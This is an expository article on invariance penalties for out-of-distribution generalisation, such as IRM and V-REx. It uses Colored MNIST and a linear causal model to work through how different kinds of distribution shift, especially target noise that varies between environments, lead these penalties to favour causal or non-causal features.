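# How the type of shift between environments breaks invariance penalties

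## Invariance penalties and the ways environments can differ

An invariance penalty is a term added to the training objective of a machine-learning model. It grows when a chosen quantity, such as the model's error, differs between sources of training data, such as hospitals, cameras or countries. Researchers developed these penalties because a model trained only to minimise its error will use whatever predicts the label in the training data, including patterns that fail elsewhere. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels by whether the landscape is green or beige, and so fails on a cow standing on a beach. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The animal's shape predicts the label equally well in both countries but the grass does not, so a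 method that treats the two countries separately can use that difference to discount the grass.

The usual small-scale test is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They put the digits 0 to 4 in class 0 and the digits 5 to 9 in class 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a classifier that recognised every digit would still get only 75% of the labels right. Finally, they coloured each digit red or green depending on its label. In the version described in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020), a green digit belongs to class 1 in 80% of cases in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test set. Colour is the unstable feature, but in both training sets it predicts the label better than digit shape, the stable feature.

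Ordinary training therefore produces a network that relies on colour. In the 2019 experiments, a small neural network reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. Colour and shape together allow at most 85% accuracy, as Krueger and colleagues point out, so the rest must come from memorising individual images. The same kind of network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test with Arjovsky and colleagues' penalty, and 71.5% in training and 68.7% at test with the penalty Krueger and colleagues proposed a year later. A network trained and tested only on greyscale images reached 73.0% at test.

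These numbers show that the penalties can recover the shape. They are weaker evidence that the penalties would do so for someone without access to the test set, since Krueger and colleagues mark some results in their table as tuned on the test set. The same paper gives results from DomainBed, a public suite of such tasks, with models selected using only data from the training environments. There, ordinary training scored 52.0% on Colored MNIST, and the two penalties scored 51.8% and 52.1%. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, summarize the wider benchmarks as showing that each invariance method helps in some situations but none consistently beats ordinary training on real-world data. The right kind of invariance depends on how the environments differ, and Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation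 Learning*, report that a procedure that picks the kind from the data is more accurate on Colored MNIST than methods with one fixed kind.

### The penalties

An environment is one source of data, with its own joint distribution Pₑ(X, Y) of inputs X and label Y. A model f has a risk in each environment, which is its expected loss there:

Rₑ(f) = Eₑ[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

Here ℓ is a loss function such as squared error. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), or ordinary training, minimises the average loss over all the data together. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the rule "green means class 1" has risks of 0.20 and 0.10 in the two training environments of Colored MNIST, and the best rule based on shape has a risk of 0.25 in both. ERM therefore selects the colour rule, which has the lower risk in both training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues set a different goal, a low risk in the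 worst of a larger set of environments, including some from which nobody has collected data. In the test environment, the colour rule has a risk of 0.90 and the shape rule still has a risk of 0.25.

Their proposal, invariant risk minimization (IRM), splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns inputs into features, and a final predictor g, which turns features into a prediction. It asks for features on which one and the same g is optimal everywhere:

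minimise Σₑ Rₑ(g∘Φ) over Φ and g, such that in every training environment e no other final predictor g′ gives a lower Rₑ(g′∘Φ)

For squared error and the usual classification loss, the optimal g outputs the expected label at each value of the features. The constraint therefore requires this expected label to be the same in both environments, at least at feature values that occur in both. Colour violates the constraint because the probability of class 1 given green is 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. Shape satisfies it, since the corresponding probability is 0.75 in both.

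Every constraint in this formula contains a training problem of its own, which makes exact IRM impractical for neural networks. The practical form, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction itself and multiplies that prediction by a dummy number s, which stays at 1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ { Rₑ(Φ) + λ · [ dRₑ(s·Φ)/ds at s = 1 ]² }

If scaling all predictions slightly up or down would lower the risk in environment e, the derivative there is not zero and the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the risk. IRMv1 is a looser check than exact IRM because it tests only whether one number, the scale of the predictions, is optimal. For example, a model that outputs zero for every input passes, so the risk term has to rule it out.

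Krueger and colleagues compare the risks directly. Their variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) is

minimise over f: Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β · Var( R₁(f), …, Rₘ(f) )

where m is the number of training environments. With β = 0 this is ERM, and as β grows it forces the risks to be equal. On the error rates above, the colour rule has a total risk of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025, the shape rule a total of 0.50 and a variance of zero, so the shape rule wins once β exceeds 80. The objective can favour a model that does worse in its easiest environment, which Krueger and colleagues admit is counterintuitive. Their justification is an assumption about the future: test environments will differ from the training environments in the same directions in which the training environments differ from each other, only perhaps by more. Colored MNIST fits this well, since the share of green digits in class 1 moves from 80%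 to 90% in training and then to 10%.

Three other requirements belong to the same family. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, requires the residuals, meaning the gaps between label and prediction, to have the same distribution in every environment. It tests subsets of the input variables, so it involves no penalty, and it does not scale to the pixels of an image. Marginal matching requires the representation Φ(X) to have the same distribution in every environment. Class-conditional matching requires this among examples with the same label. Wang and Veitch observe that such requirements often contradict one another.

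### The kinds of shift

Probability theory allows two ways of writing the joint distribution of inputs and label:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

The joint distribution of inputs X and label Y can be factored as P(X)P(Y | X) or as P(Y)P(X | Y). Both factorizations are always valid, but the direction of causation determines which factor we can expect to stay the same when the other changes. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that this direction matters for learning. If the inputs cause the label, P(Y | X) describes a mechanism, and we can hope that it stays the same when the distribution of inputs changes. As Schölkopf notes in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), many practical classifiers instead predict a cause from its effects, much as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. In these problems, which are called anticausal,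 P(X | Y) describes the mechanism.

The two factorisations give names to most of the ways in which environments can differ:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. One hospital has older patients than another, but a patient of a given age runs the same risk in both.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. A disease is more common in one hospital's district, but the sick have the same symptoms everywhere, and so do the healthy.
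- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes. Patients with the same record have a different chance of the disease in the two hospitals. Where X consists of causes of Y, the causal relation itself has changed.
- Environment-dependent noise: the unpredictable part of the label has a different variance in different environments. Both hospitals record blood pressure, and one of them has a worse instrument.
- Input-dependent noise: the label is harder to predict at some inputs than at others, by the same amount in every environment. Blood pressure might be more erratic in the old than in the young, in both hospitals alike.

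Input-dependent noise matters only when something else, such as the age of the patients, also changes between environments, because it is not a shift by itself. It is easily confused with environment-dependent noise because researchers use the word "heteroskedasticity" for both. Krueger and colleagues use it in the usual statistical sense, for noise that depends on the input, and say in a footnote that Arjovsky and colleagues use it for noise that depends on the environment.

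The categories also overlap. Label shift usually changes P(Y | X) as well, and Krueger and colleagues classify every change as covariate shift, concept shift or a combination of the two. The category also depends on which features one considers, and this matters more for what the penalties do. In Colored MNIST, the distribution of the label given colour changes between environments, which is concept shift, but the distribution of the label given shape stays the same. A method that searches for invariant features looks for a set of features without concept shift, or without whatever kind of change it measures.

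*Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) describes an older remedy for pure covariate shift, which is to weight each training example by p_test(x)/p_train(x) so that the training data stand in for the test data. This requires some knowledge of the test inputs, whereas invariance penalties are meant for cases where nobody has seen any.

### A linear example

A model with three variables is enough to show what each penalty does under each kind of shift. Krueger and colleagues analyse it as the simplest case of a family of linear models from Arjovsky and colleagues:

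X1 = N1,  Y = w1·X1 + NY,  X2 = w2·Y + N2

The noise terms N1, NY and N2 are independent, with mean zero and variances v1, vY and v2. The learner predicts Y from X1 and X2 as a·X1 + b·X2, choosing a and b to keep the squared error low.

The equations are to be read from right to left, as instructions for producing the data. X1 is a cause of Y because it appears in the instruction for Y, and X2 is an effect of Y because Y appears in the instruction for X2. An intervention replaces one of the instructions, or the noise in it, and leaves the others alone. Setting X2 to 5 for every example has no influence on Y, although X2 was a good predictor of Y before. Setting X1 to 5 moves the average of Y to 5·w1. Colored MNIST has the same layout, since Arjovsky and colleagues made the label from the digit and the colour from the label: shape stands in the place of X1 and colour in the place of X2. (Wang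 and Veitch classify the same benchmark as anticausal, a disagreement that starts to matter when class proportions change.)

Most of the shifts listed above correspond to changing one parameter of the model. Changing v1 changes the distribution of X1 but not that of Y given X1, which is covariate shift in X1. A change in vY is environment-dependent noise. A change in w1 is concept shift in the causal relation, while a change in w2 or v2 affects only what can be inferred about Y from X2. Input-dependent noise requires the variance of NY to depend on X1. Label shift does not fit this model naturally because Y is downstream of X1, so it needs a version in which Y comes first.

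To find the risk, substitute the equations into the prediction and subtract Y. The error is

(a + w1·(b·w2 − 1))·N1 + (b·w2 − 1)·NY + b·N2

and since the noises are independent with mean zero, the expected squared error is the sum of their variances, each times the square of its coefficient:

R = (a + w1·(b·w2 − 1))²·v1 + (b·w2 − 1)²·vY + b²·v2

If two environments differ only in v2, the first two terms of the risk are the same in both, so the risks differ by b² times the difference in v2. They are equal only when b = 0. The risk is then (a − w1)²·v1 + vY, which is smallest when a = w1. Equalising the risks and then minimising them gives the prediction w1·X1, which uses the cause with its true coefficient and ignores the effect. This is the case in which V-REx works as intended.

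With w1 = w2 = 1, v1 = vY = 1, and v2 equal to 0.5 in one training environment and 1.5 in the other, ERM chooses a = b = 0.5 and has risks of 0.375 and 0.625. The invariant, causal rule a = 1, b = 0 has a risk of 1 in both, twice the ERM average. It does better only when X2 gets much noisier. The two rules have equal risk at v2 = 3, and at v2 = 10 the ERM rule has a risk of 2.75, compared with 1 for the causal rule. The causal rule therefore protects against a large increase in X2's noise, but has a noticeably higher risk than ERM if the test environment resembles the training data.

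V-REx with a finite β moves b only part of the way to zero. In this example, a β of 100 lowers b from 0.5 to about 0.27, and reaching 0.07 takes a β of 10,000. The variance of the risks shrinks with the fourth power of b, so the penalty does very little to reduce b further once b is small.

IRM gives the same answer for a different reason. With both features in the representation, the best coefficients (a, b) are (1/3, 2/3) in the first environment and (0.6, 0.4) in the second, so no single final predictor is optimal in both. With X1 alone, the best coefficient is 1 in both. For IRMv1, the derivatives in the two environments differ by 2b² times the difference in v2, so both can be zero only if b = 0. The remaining condition, a·(a − w1) = 0, has the solutions a = w1 and a = 0. The risk term favors a = w1, because always predicting zero has a risk of 2 here.

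Marginal and class-conditional matching also keep X1 and exclude X2, because the spread of a·X1 + b·X2 changes with v2 unless b = 0, both over all examples and among examples with the same Y. Invariant causal prediction is more cautious. X1 passes its test because the residuals from X1 have the same distribution in both environments, but the empty set of variables also passes, because changing v2 does not affect the distribution of Y. Peters and colleagues report only the variables common to every set that passes, so here they would report none. This caution suits their aim of making causal claims with controlled confidence, though someone who only wants to predict Y would use X1. Adding an environment with a different v1 would resolve the ambiguity, because the variance of Y would then differ between environments and the empty set would fail.

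### What has to stay the same

The choice of penalty hardly matters when only v2 changes. It matters when something else changes, because each method accepts the causal feature X1 only if certain other quantities are equal in all environments. Substituting a = w1 and b = 0 into each method's requirement gives these conditions.

| Method | What it compares between environments | What must stay fixed for X1 to pass |
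|---|---|---|
| IRM and IRMv1 | the best final predictor | the expected label given X1, so w1 |
| V-REx | the risk | w1 and the noise variance vY |
| Invariant causal prediction | the distribution of the residuals | w1 and the whole distribution of NY |
| Marginal matching | the distribution of the representation | the distribution of X1, so v1 |
| Class-conditional matching | the distribution of the representation given the label | the distribution of X1 given Y; with w1 fixed, both v1 and vY |

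IRM is deliberately the most permissive about noise. Peters and colleagues allow interventions on any variable except the label Y, so the inputs can have any distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues also allow the variance of the label's noise to change within a finite range, because, they argue, noise levels vary in real problems and this doesn't change the best prediction. In their version of the three-variable model, the variances of N1 and NY rise together from 10 to 20, so no method that requires equal risks can find the causal rule. Krueger and colleagues rule out interventions on Y, as Peters and colleagues do, and consider this not overly restrictive. Their proofs for V-REx also require that the inputs include the causes of Y and that the label be equally hard to predict at every input. Without that last condition, a change in the mix of inputs could change the risk of even a good model.

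Marginal matching behaves in almost the opposite way. It excludes X1 if the spread of X1 changes, although this does not harm the prediction w1·X1, and it keeps X1 if w1 changes, although this does harm the prediction. It misses the change in w1 because it does not compare labels. Class-conditional matching is the most demanding penalty in the table, which assumes that X1 causes Y. If the label instead causes the features, the distribution of the features given the label is the mechanism, so it is natural to require that distribution to stay fixed.

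Wang and Veitch turn this into a rule for problems in which an unobserved common cause links the label to irrelevant properties of the input, and only the distribution of that common cause changes between environments. Class-conditional matching fits the anticausal problems. When the stable features cause the label and the label's other associations are unstable, the label's distribution given the representation should stay the same across environments. IRM relaxes this condition by requiring only the label's expected value given the representation to stay the same. Marginal matching fits problems in which the common cause influences the label directly but does not affect the stable features. Behnam and Wang start from the same three conditions and call them fundamentally incompatible. They say that class-conditional matching on a causal problem removes the signal that runs from the features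 to the label. According to Wang and Veitch, the wrong condition can also make a model depend more on the unstable features than it would without a penalty.

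## Target noise that differs between environments

In the example of the two hospitals, one records blood pressure with a worse instrument. A model could be asked to predict the recorded pressure, Y, from the patient's age, X1, which is a cause of Y, and the dose of medicine, X2, which is an effect of Y because a doctor prescribes it after seeing the reading. The worse instrument makes the reading harder to predict from age, but it doesn't weaken the link between reading and dose, because doctors respond to the recorded number, including any error in it. A penalty on unequal errors will therefore favour the dose, even though the next hospital may prescribe by different guidelines.

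The linear example shows how far this goes. With Y = w1·X1 + NY and X2 = w2·Y + N2, the risk of the rule a·X1 + b·X2 was

R = (a + w1·(b·w2 − 1))²·v1 + (b·w2 − 1)²·vY + b²·v2

If two environments differ only in vY, the first and last terms are the same in both, so the risks differ by (b·w2 − 1)² times the difference in vY. They are equal only when b = 1/w2. The first term is then a²·v1, so the risk is lowest at a = 0. Krueger and colleagues use this derivation in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* to show that requiring equal risks now makes the predictor use the effect and ignore the cause, the reverse of what happened when only v2 changed.

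The reason is that X2 is the only feature that contains a copy of NY. A rule based on X1 alone leaves all of NY in its error, so its risk increases with vY. A rule can remove NY from its error only by using X2 to cancel it.

Suppose w1, w2, v1 and v2 all equal 1 in both training environments, while vY is 1 in one and 4 in the other. In the test environment, vY is 1, but w2 is −1.

| Rule | a | b | Risk, vY = 1 | Risk, vY = 4 | Risk at test |
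|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 5.49 |
| V-REx, β = 100 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 7.24 |
| Exactly equal risks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Always predicting zero would give a test risk of 2. ERM has a higher test risk than that, and the penalty raises it further because a larger β moves more weight from the cause to the effect.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how the test environments differ from the training ones. V-REx suits test environments that continue the shift seen in training, and here only vY shifts. If vY rises to 10 and nothing else changes, the rule X2 still has a risk of 1, while the causal rule has a risk of 10. A linear rule's risk stays bounded as vY grows only if b = 1, and X2 alone has the lowest risk of any such rule. Arjovsky and colleagues consider the opposite set of environments, in which the target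 noise stays within a finite range but the equations for X1 and X2 can change in any way, for example by fixing X2 at a million. Only the causal rule has a bounded risk over that set. Two training environments with the same w2 provide no evidence that w2 will change, so V-REx does not protect against such a change.

Changing target noise can do harm even when none of the features is an effect of Y. With X1 alone and w1 = 1, the risk is (a − 1)²·v1 + vY. If only vY changes, the gap between the risks is the same for every a, so the penalty doesn't affect the choice of a. The penalty can do harm when v1 and vY move in opposite directions. If v1 = 4 and vY = 1 in one environment and v1 = 1 and vY = 4 in the other, the causal rule (a = 1) has risks of 1 and 4. Equal risks require (a − 1)² = 1, so a = 0 or a = 2. The penalty therefore favors dropping X1 or doubling its coefficient, although either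 choice raises the risk to 5 in both environments.

### Why IRM usually keeps the cause

IRM compares the best final predictors instead of the risks. The best coefficient on X1 alone is w1 whatever the noise, so in the worked example it is 1 in both environments. The best coefficient on X2 alone is Var(Y)/(Var(Y) + 1), which is 2/3 in the first environment, where Var(Y) is 2, and 5/6 in the second, where it is 5. With both features available, the best pair (a, b) is (1/2, 1/2) in the first environment and (1/5, 4/5) in the second. Only the predictor that uses X1 alone therefore satisfies IRM's condition.

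A representation can also blend the two features into a single number, a·X1 + b·X2, so these three cases don't settle the matter. The IRMv1 penalty is zero for such a blend if rescaling it would not lower the risk in either environment. With w1 = w2 = v1 = 1 this condition reads

(a + b)·(a + b − 1) + vY·b·(b − 1) + v2·b² = 0

The invariance condition can hold at two values of vY only if b·(b − 1) = 0. If b = 0, then either a = 1, which is the causal rule, or a = 0, which is a useless rule that the risk term excludes. If b = 1, then a² + a + v2 = 0. This has no real solution at v2 = 1, which leaves IRM with the causal rule.

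It has a solution when v2 is 0.25 or less. If the doses follow the readings closely, say with v2 = 0.1, the blend X2 − 0.11·X1 passes the test in both environments. Its risk is 0.11 in each, far below the causal rule's 1 and 4, so IRM selects it. At w2 = −1 and vY = 1, the blend's risk is about 8.6. IRMv1's approximation doesn't cause this failure, because the same coefficient on the blend is optimal in both environments, so the blend also satisfies exact IRM, at least among linear predictors.

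The example does not contradict Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for linear models. For two features and a one-number representation, the theorem requires more than three training environments, and they must differ in enough directions. Adding environments that differ only in vY wouldn't help, since the blend satisfies the condition at every value of vY. Adding one environment with a different v1 would rule out the blend. The same happens in the example that opens Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, where the variances of X1 and of the target noise rise together, and only b = 0 satisfies the condition. IRM therefore tolerates changing target noise only if something else also changes or X2 is a fairly noisy effect.

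It also depends on the label being a quantity whose variance can change while its expected value stays the same. This is impossible for a label that is either 0 or 1, because its variance is p·(1 − p), where p is the probability of class 1. In a version of Colored MNIST, careless annotators might flip 25% of the labels in one environment and 35% in the other. Shape would then give the recorded label in 75% of cases in one environment and 65% in the other, while colour could match it in 80% of cases in both. For a classifier, more label noise amounts to a change in the causal relation itself, so IRM and V-REx would both reject shape and accept colour.

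### The simulated equations

Krueger and colleagues tested both penalties in 2020 on simulated data that Arjovsky and colleagues had designed a year earlier. The simulations follow the linear example, except that X1 and X2 each consist of ten variables. The three training environments have 1,000 examples each and differ in a scale parameter e, set to 0.2, 2 and 5. Krueger and colleagues ran seven trials per setting and measured the mean squared error between the estimated coefficients and the correct ones, which are zero for the non-causal variables X2.

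Three letters name each setting. F stands for fully observed, and P for partially observed, which means that a hidden variable influences X1, Y and X2. O means that the noise on the effect X2 varies between environments, and E that the target noise varies. In settings marked U the learner receives the variables as they are, and in those marked S it receives a scrambled mixture of them. (Arjovsky and colleagues' description of the simulations prints the formulas for O and E the other way round. That contradicts their own names for the two cases, "homoskedastic" and "heteroskedastic" Y-noise, and it would also contradict the derivation above, so it looks like a slip.)

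| Setting | Coefficients | IRM | V-REx | V-REx with Var(Y) subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOU, effect noise varies | causal | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| FOU, effect noise varies | non-causal | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| FEU, target noise varies | causal | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| FEU, target noise varies | non-causal | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |
| FOS, effect noise varies | causal | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.919 |
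| FES, target noise varies | causal | 0.039 | 7.765 | 0.860 |

When the noise on the effect varies, the two penalties are about equally accurate, with or without a hidden variable. When the target noise varies, V-REx is far off. In FEU its error is mainly on the non-causal coefficients, 19.15 against IRM's 0.10. This fits the derivation, which gives a coefficient of 1/w2, very large when w2 is small. The evidence is less clear for the derivation's other prediction, that the causal coefficients vanish. The error of 0.039 on these could mean that V-REx dropped small coefficients or that it estimated larger ones slightly wrongly, and Krueger and colleagues don't report how large the causal coefficients are. In the scrambled settings, the error on the non-causal coefficients is zero to four decimals for all methods, including the failing ones, so the table above omits it.

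These data suit IRM because their designers chose them to show its advantages. Krueger and colleagues also compared the methods on two simulated control tasks, a walking figure and a finger that spins an object. They expected randomness in the environment and in the learner's behaviour to make both the inputs and the noise vary. V-REx did better than IRM and ERM on both tasks, averaged over ten runs. Krueger and colleagues took this to mean that V-REx's robustness to changing inputs outweighed its trouble with varying noise. Nobody measured how much the inputs or the noise varied, so the result shows only that uneven noise need not make V-REx do worse than the other methods.

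### Matching the residuals

Comparing the whole distribution of the errors between environments, instead of their average square, does not solve the problem. The causal rule's residual is NY, whose distribution changes when its variance does, so this stricter test also rejects the causal rule. The error of a general linear rule contains NY unless b = 1/w2, so a penalty that required identical error distributions would lead to the same rule as V-REx.

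Invariant causal prediction, which tests each set of variables separately, is safer. In the worked example, the residual variances in the two environments are 1 and 4 for X1, 2/3 and 5/6 for X2, 1/2 and 4/5 for the two together, and 2 and 5 for the empty set. Every set fails because its residual variance changes, so the method identifies no causes. That is little help to someone who needs a prediction, but the method does not select the effect. In the 2019 simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, invariant causal prediction also rejected most variables as causes, which gave large errors on the causal coefficients and small errors on the non-causal ones.

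### Subtracting a baseline from each risk

No model can remove this noise, so an obvious fix is to subtract an estimate of it from each environment's risk before comparing the risks. Krueger and colleagues tried using the variance of Y as the estimate. This works in the worked example, where the variances of Y are 2 and 5, so the causal rule's corrected risks are 1 − 2 and 4 − 5, both equal to −1. The corrected risks are also equal at b = 2, but the uncorrected risks there are at least 5 and 8, so V-REx would choose the causal rule.

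The repair failed in the simulations (last column of the table). It reduced the very large error in FEU but left it ten times as high as IRM's, and it made V-REx fail in the settings where it had worked. In a fully observed setting, the variance of Y is w1²·v1 + vY. If v1 and vY had both been constant in FOU, the repair would have subtracted the same number from every risk, which cannot change a penalty on differences between risks. But the causal error rose from 0.001 to 0.816, so the variance of X1 must have differed between environments too. This agrees with Arjovsky and colleagues' statement that the simulations extend their opening example, where a single parameter sets the variance of both X1 and the target noise.

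Once v1 changes, the baseline removes too much. The causal rule's corrected risk is vY − (w1²·v1 + vY) = −w1²·v1, which is no longer equal across environments. Suppose, for instance, that v1 and v2 both equal e² while vY stays at 1, with w1 = w2 = 1. The corrected risks are then equal only if

(a + b − 1)² + b² = 1

and the rule with the lowest risk on this curve is a = 0, b = 1. The correction makes V-REx choose the effect in a case where it would otherwise have found the cause. Errors near 1 on both kinds of coefficient in FOU are roughly what one would expect from this.

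A second candidate for the baseline is the lowest risk that any model can reach in the environment. A model's regret is the difference between its risk and this minimum. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) proposed choosing the model with the smallest worst-case regret rather than the smallest worst-case risk. They illustrate the advantage with two distributions, one that always yields 0.1 and a noisy one that yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must guess the mean, with squared error, and may answer only 0.3 or 0.6. On the noisy distribution, these answers have risks of 0.29 and 0.26, of which 0.25 is unavoidable noise. On the constant distribution, their risks are 0.04 and 0.25. Minimizing worst-case regret selects 0.3. Minimizing worst-case risk selects 0.6, which lowers the risk by 0.03 on the noisy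 distribution but raises it by 0.21 on the constant one.

The correction helps little in the linear example. The lowest achievable risk is 0.5 when vY = 1 and 0.8 when vY = 4, so the causal rule has regrets of 0.5 and 3.2. The rule with the smallest worst-case regret has a = 0.32 and b = 0.68, with a regret of about 0.07 in both environments. When w2 = −1 at test, its risk is 5.2, only slightly below ERM's 5.5. The baseline is wrong because the model with the lowest risk in each environment uses X2. The right baseline would be vY, the lowest risk achievable from the causes alone, but computing it requires knowing which features are causes.

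Arjovsky and colleagues had already given a general reason to expect this. They proved that, under standard technical conditions, minimising the largest baseline-corrected risk gives a model that ordinary training (ERM) would also find on some reweighted mixture of the environments. Here the minimax-regret rule is the ERM rule for a mixture with about 39% of its examples from the noisier environment. Reweighting changes the model's coefficient on X2 but never brings it to zero.

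Agarwal and Zhang aimed for guarantees on test distributions that reweight the training data, so their guarantees don't cover a relation that reverses at test time. They also acknowledge that minimizing the largest regret can select a poor model. In one of their examples, model A has a risk of 0.5 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second, while model B has a risk of just over 0.5 in the first and 0.4 in the second. Model B looks better, but model C, with risks of 0 and 1, sets the baseline in the first environment at 0. Minimizing the largest regret then selects model A because its risk in the first environment is slightly lower than model B's.

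They suggest that IRM itself can be read as minimising the pooled risk subject to a small regret in each environment. If regret is measured against all linear rules, this constraint excludes the causal rule, whose regrets are 0.5 and 3.2. Exact IRM holds the representation fixed and compares only final predictors on the same features. With X1 alone, no other final predictor does better in either environment, so the regret is zero. The causal rule therefore satisfies IRM despite the noise, because IRM never compares it with a rule that uses X2.

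### Conditions on the mean and on the residuals

*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) considers linear rules in two environments and allows their risks to differ. It looks for coefficients at which the derivative of the gap R₁ − R₂ is zero, and adds a penalty, with weight γ, on the distance from that point. At γ = 0 the method is ordinary least squares on the two environments, and as γ grows the coefficients approach the point where the derivative is zero. If X1 is the only feature, the gap is (a − w1)² times the difference in v1, plus the difference in vY. The second term does not depend on a, so the derivative is zero at a = w1 however much the target noise differs between environments. This fixes the case above in which V-REx discarded a good feature to equalize the risks.

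The theorem gives conditions under which the flat point is the causal rule. The causal rule's residual, r, is the part of Y that Y's causes do not predict.

- The expected value of Y given its causes is linear and the same in every environment. This is weaker than the condition of invariant causal prediction, which fixes the whole distribution of Y given its causes.
- For every feature Xj, the average of the product Xj·r is the same in every environment. It need not be zero, so hidden common causes are allowed if their contribution is stable.
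- The two environments differ enough in the variances and covariances of the features for the flat point to be unique.

The listed conditions do not require equal risks or an equal variance of r. For features that cause Y, the first condition already makes the average product zero, so the noise can vary freely. The second condition is harder to meet because it covers all features, including effects of Y. In the linear example, r is NY, and the average of X2·NY is w2·vY, which is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. The condition fails whenever the noise affects a feature. The method then behaves like V-REx. The gap in the worked example is 3·(b − 1)², which is flat at b = 1 for any a, and the pooled risk selects a = 0.

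When several variances change, the failure is gradual. With w1 = w2 = 1 and some change in v1, the flat point has

b = ΔvY / (ΔvY + Δv2)

where Δ stands for the difference between the environments. If only the effect's noise changes, b is 0. If the two noises change by the same amount, the rule puts half its weight on the effect.

Berarducci and colleagues simulate a case of this kind. A hidden variable influences X1 and Y, X2 is an effect of Y, and the second environment shifts all three observed variables. The causal coefficients of X1 and X2 are 1 and 0, but the estimates approach 0.44 and −0.92. They present this as a difference in aims, since a stable prediction may need to use the effect when Y itself shifts. Their robustness guarantee covers only environments whose variances and covariances stay within bounds set by the training data. It does not require a causal interpretation, but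 it would not help in a hospital where the prescribing rule has reversed.

Even when interventions affect only the features, the gain on real data depends on the amount of data. The same researchers predicted the activity of one gene from nine others in human retinal cells, using one training environment without targeted interventions and one with interventions on four of the nine. They tested on 417 other interventions. Least squares had the lower error in about 75% of the test environments with all the training cells, more than 12,000, but in only 23% with 100 cells from each training environment.

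### Changing noise as a source of information

Uneven noise can still reveal the entire causal graph, as Montagna (2025) proves in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*. If the causal relations are the same in every environment, the noise is Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes, then one base environment and two others with sufficiently different noise variances are enough to determine which variables cause which, even when the relations are nonlinear.

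The linear example shows where the information is. With Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the joint density of X1, Y and X2 is, apart from a constant,

−½ · [ X1²/v1 + (Y − w1·X1)²/vY + (X2 − w2·Y)²/v2 ]

When only vY changes, only the middle term changes, and that term contains Y, X1 and the causal coefficient between them, but not X2. So the shift that leads V-REx to rely on the effect also reveals the causal equation, provided one compares joint distributions instead of a predictor's errors. Montagna's proof does this in general form by comparing the second derivatives of the log-density between environments.

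One such comparison is not enough, because the same middle term could come from a model in which Y causes X1 and the noise on X1 has changed. Montagna's theorem removes this ambiguity by requiring the noise of every variable to change, by different proportions, across the additional environments. The theorem applies to variables already measured and separated, such as age and dose, so it cannot directly replace a penalty on a network that takes pixels as input.

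## Harder examples that are more common in one environment

A penalty on unequal risks can also reject the stable feature when the label depends on it in exactly the same way everywhere. Suppose that annotators label coloured digits, and that they mislabel 10% of the neatly written digits and 30% of the scrawled ones. They are equally careful in both training environments, but 80% of the digits are neat in the first and only 20% in the second. The best rule that uses shape alone names the class to which the digit belongs, and its error rates are

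0.8 · 0.10 + 0.2 · 0.30 = 0.14 and 0.2 · 0.10 + 0.8 · 0.30 = 0.26

Suppose also that colour matches the recorded label in 82% of cases in the first environment and 78% in the second, so the colour rule has risks of 0.18 and 0.22. Both rules have a total risk of 0.40. The variance of the risks is 0.0036 for shape and 0.0004 for colour, so the V-REx objective is lower for colour than for shape at any β above zero. If colour matches the label in only 10% of test cases, the colour rule has a risk of 0.90, while the shape rule's risk stays between 0.10 and 0.30 whatever the mix of digits.

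### Where the gap comes from

Let pₑ(x) be the share of inputs of kind x in environment e, and r(x) the stable rule's expected loss on them. The gap between its risks is

R₁ − R₂ = Σₓ [ p₁(x) − p₂(x) ] · r(x)

The gap in risk is zero if the mix of inputs is the same in both environments or if r(x) is the same for every kind of input. With 80% neat digits in both environments, the shape rule has a risk of 0.14 in both. With 20% label noise on all digits, it has a risk of 0.20 in both, whatever the mix.

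Krueger and colleagues assume in their proofs that every input is equally difficult. They mention in a footnote that they could have assumed a fixed distribution of inputs instead, but they find this hard to justify when environments come from interventions on the inputs.

Equal difficulty is a strong assumption for a classifier, because inputs near the boundary between two classes are usually harder to classify. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the label is 1 whenever X1 plus standard normal noise exceeds zero. X1 has a standard deviation of 2 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. The best rule based on X1 predicts 1 when X1 is positive. It is wrong in about 15% of cases in the first environment and 35% in the second, where more values lie near zero.

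The linear example behaves in the same way. Suppose that NY has variance X1² at each value of X1, and that X1 has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The average noise variance is then also 1 and 4, and only this average enters the risk of a linear rule. With w1 = w2 = v2 = 1, the risks are equal only if

3·(a + b − 1)² + 3·(b − 1)² = 0

The only solution is a = 0 and b = 1, the rule that V-REx also approached when a worse instrument raised the noise in one environment. Berarducci and colleagues write that the equality of the causal rule's risks depends on a special linear model with additive shifts. Their own method looks for a flat point, which here is again a = 0 and b = 1, so it also moves towards the effect.

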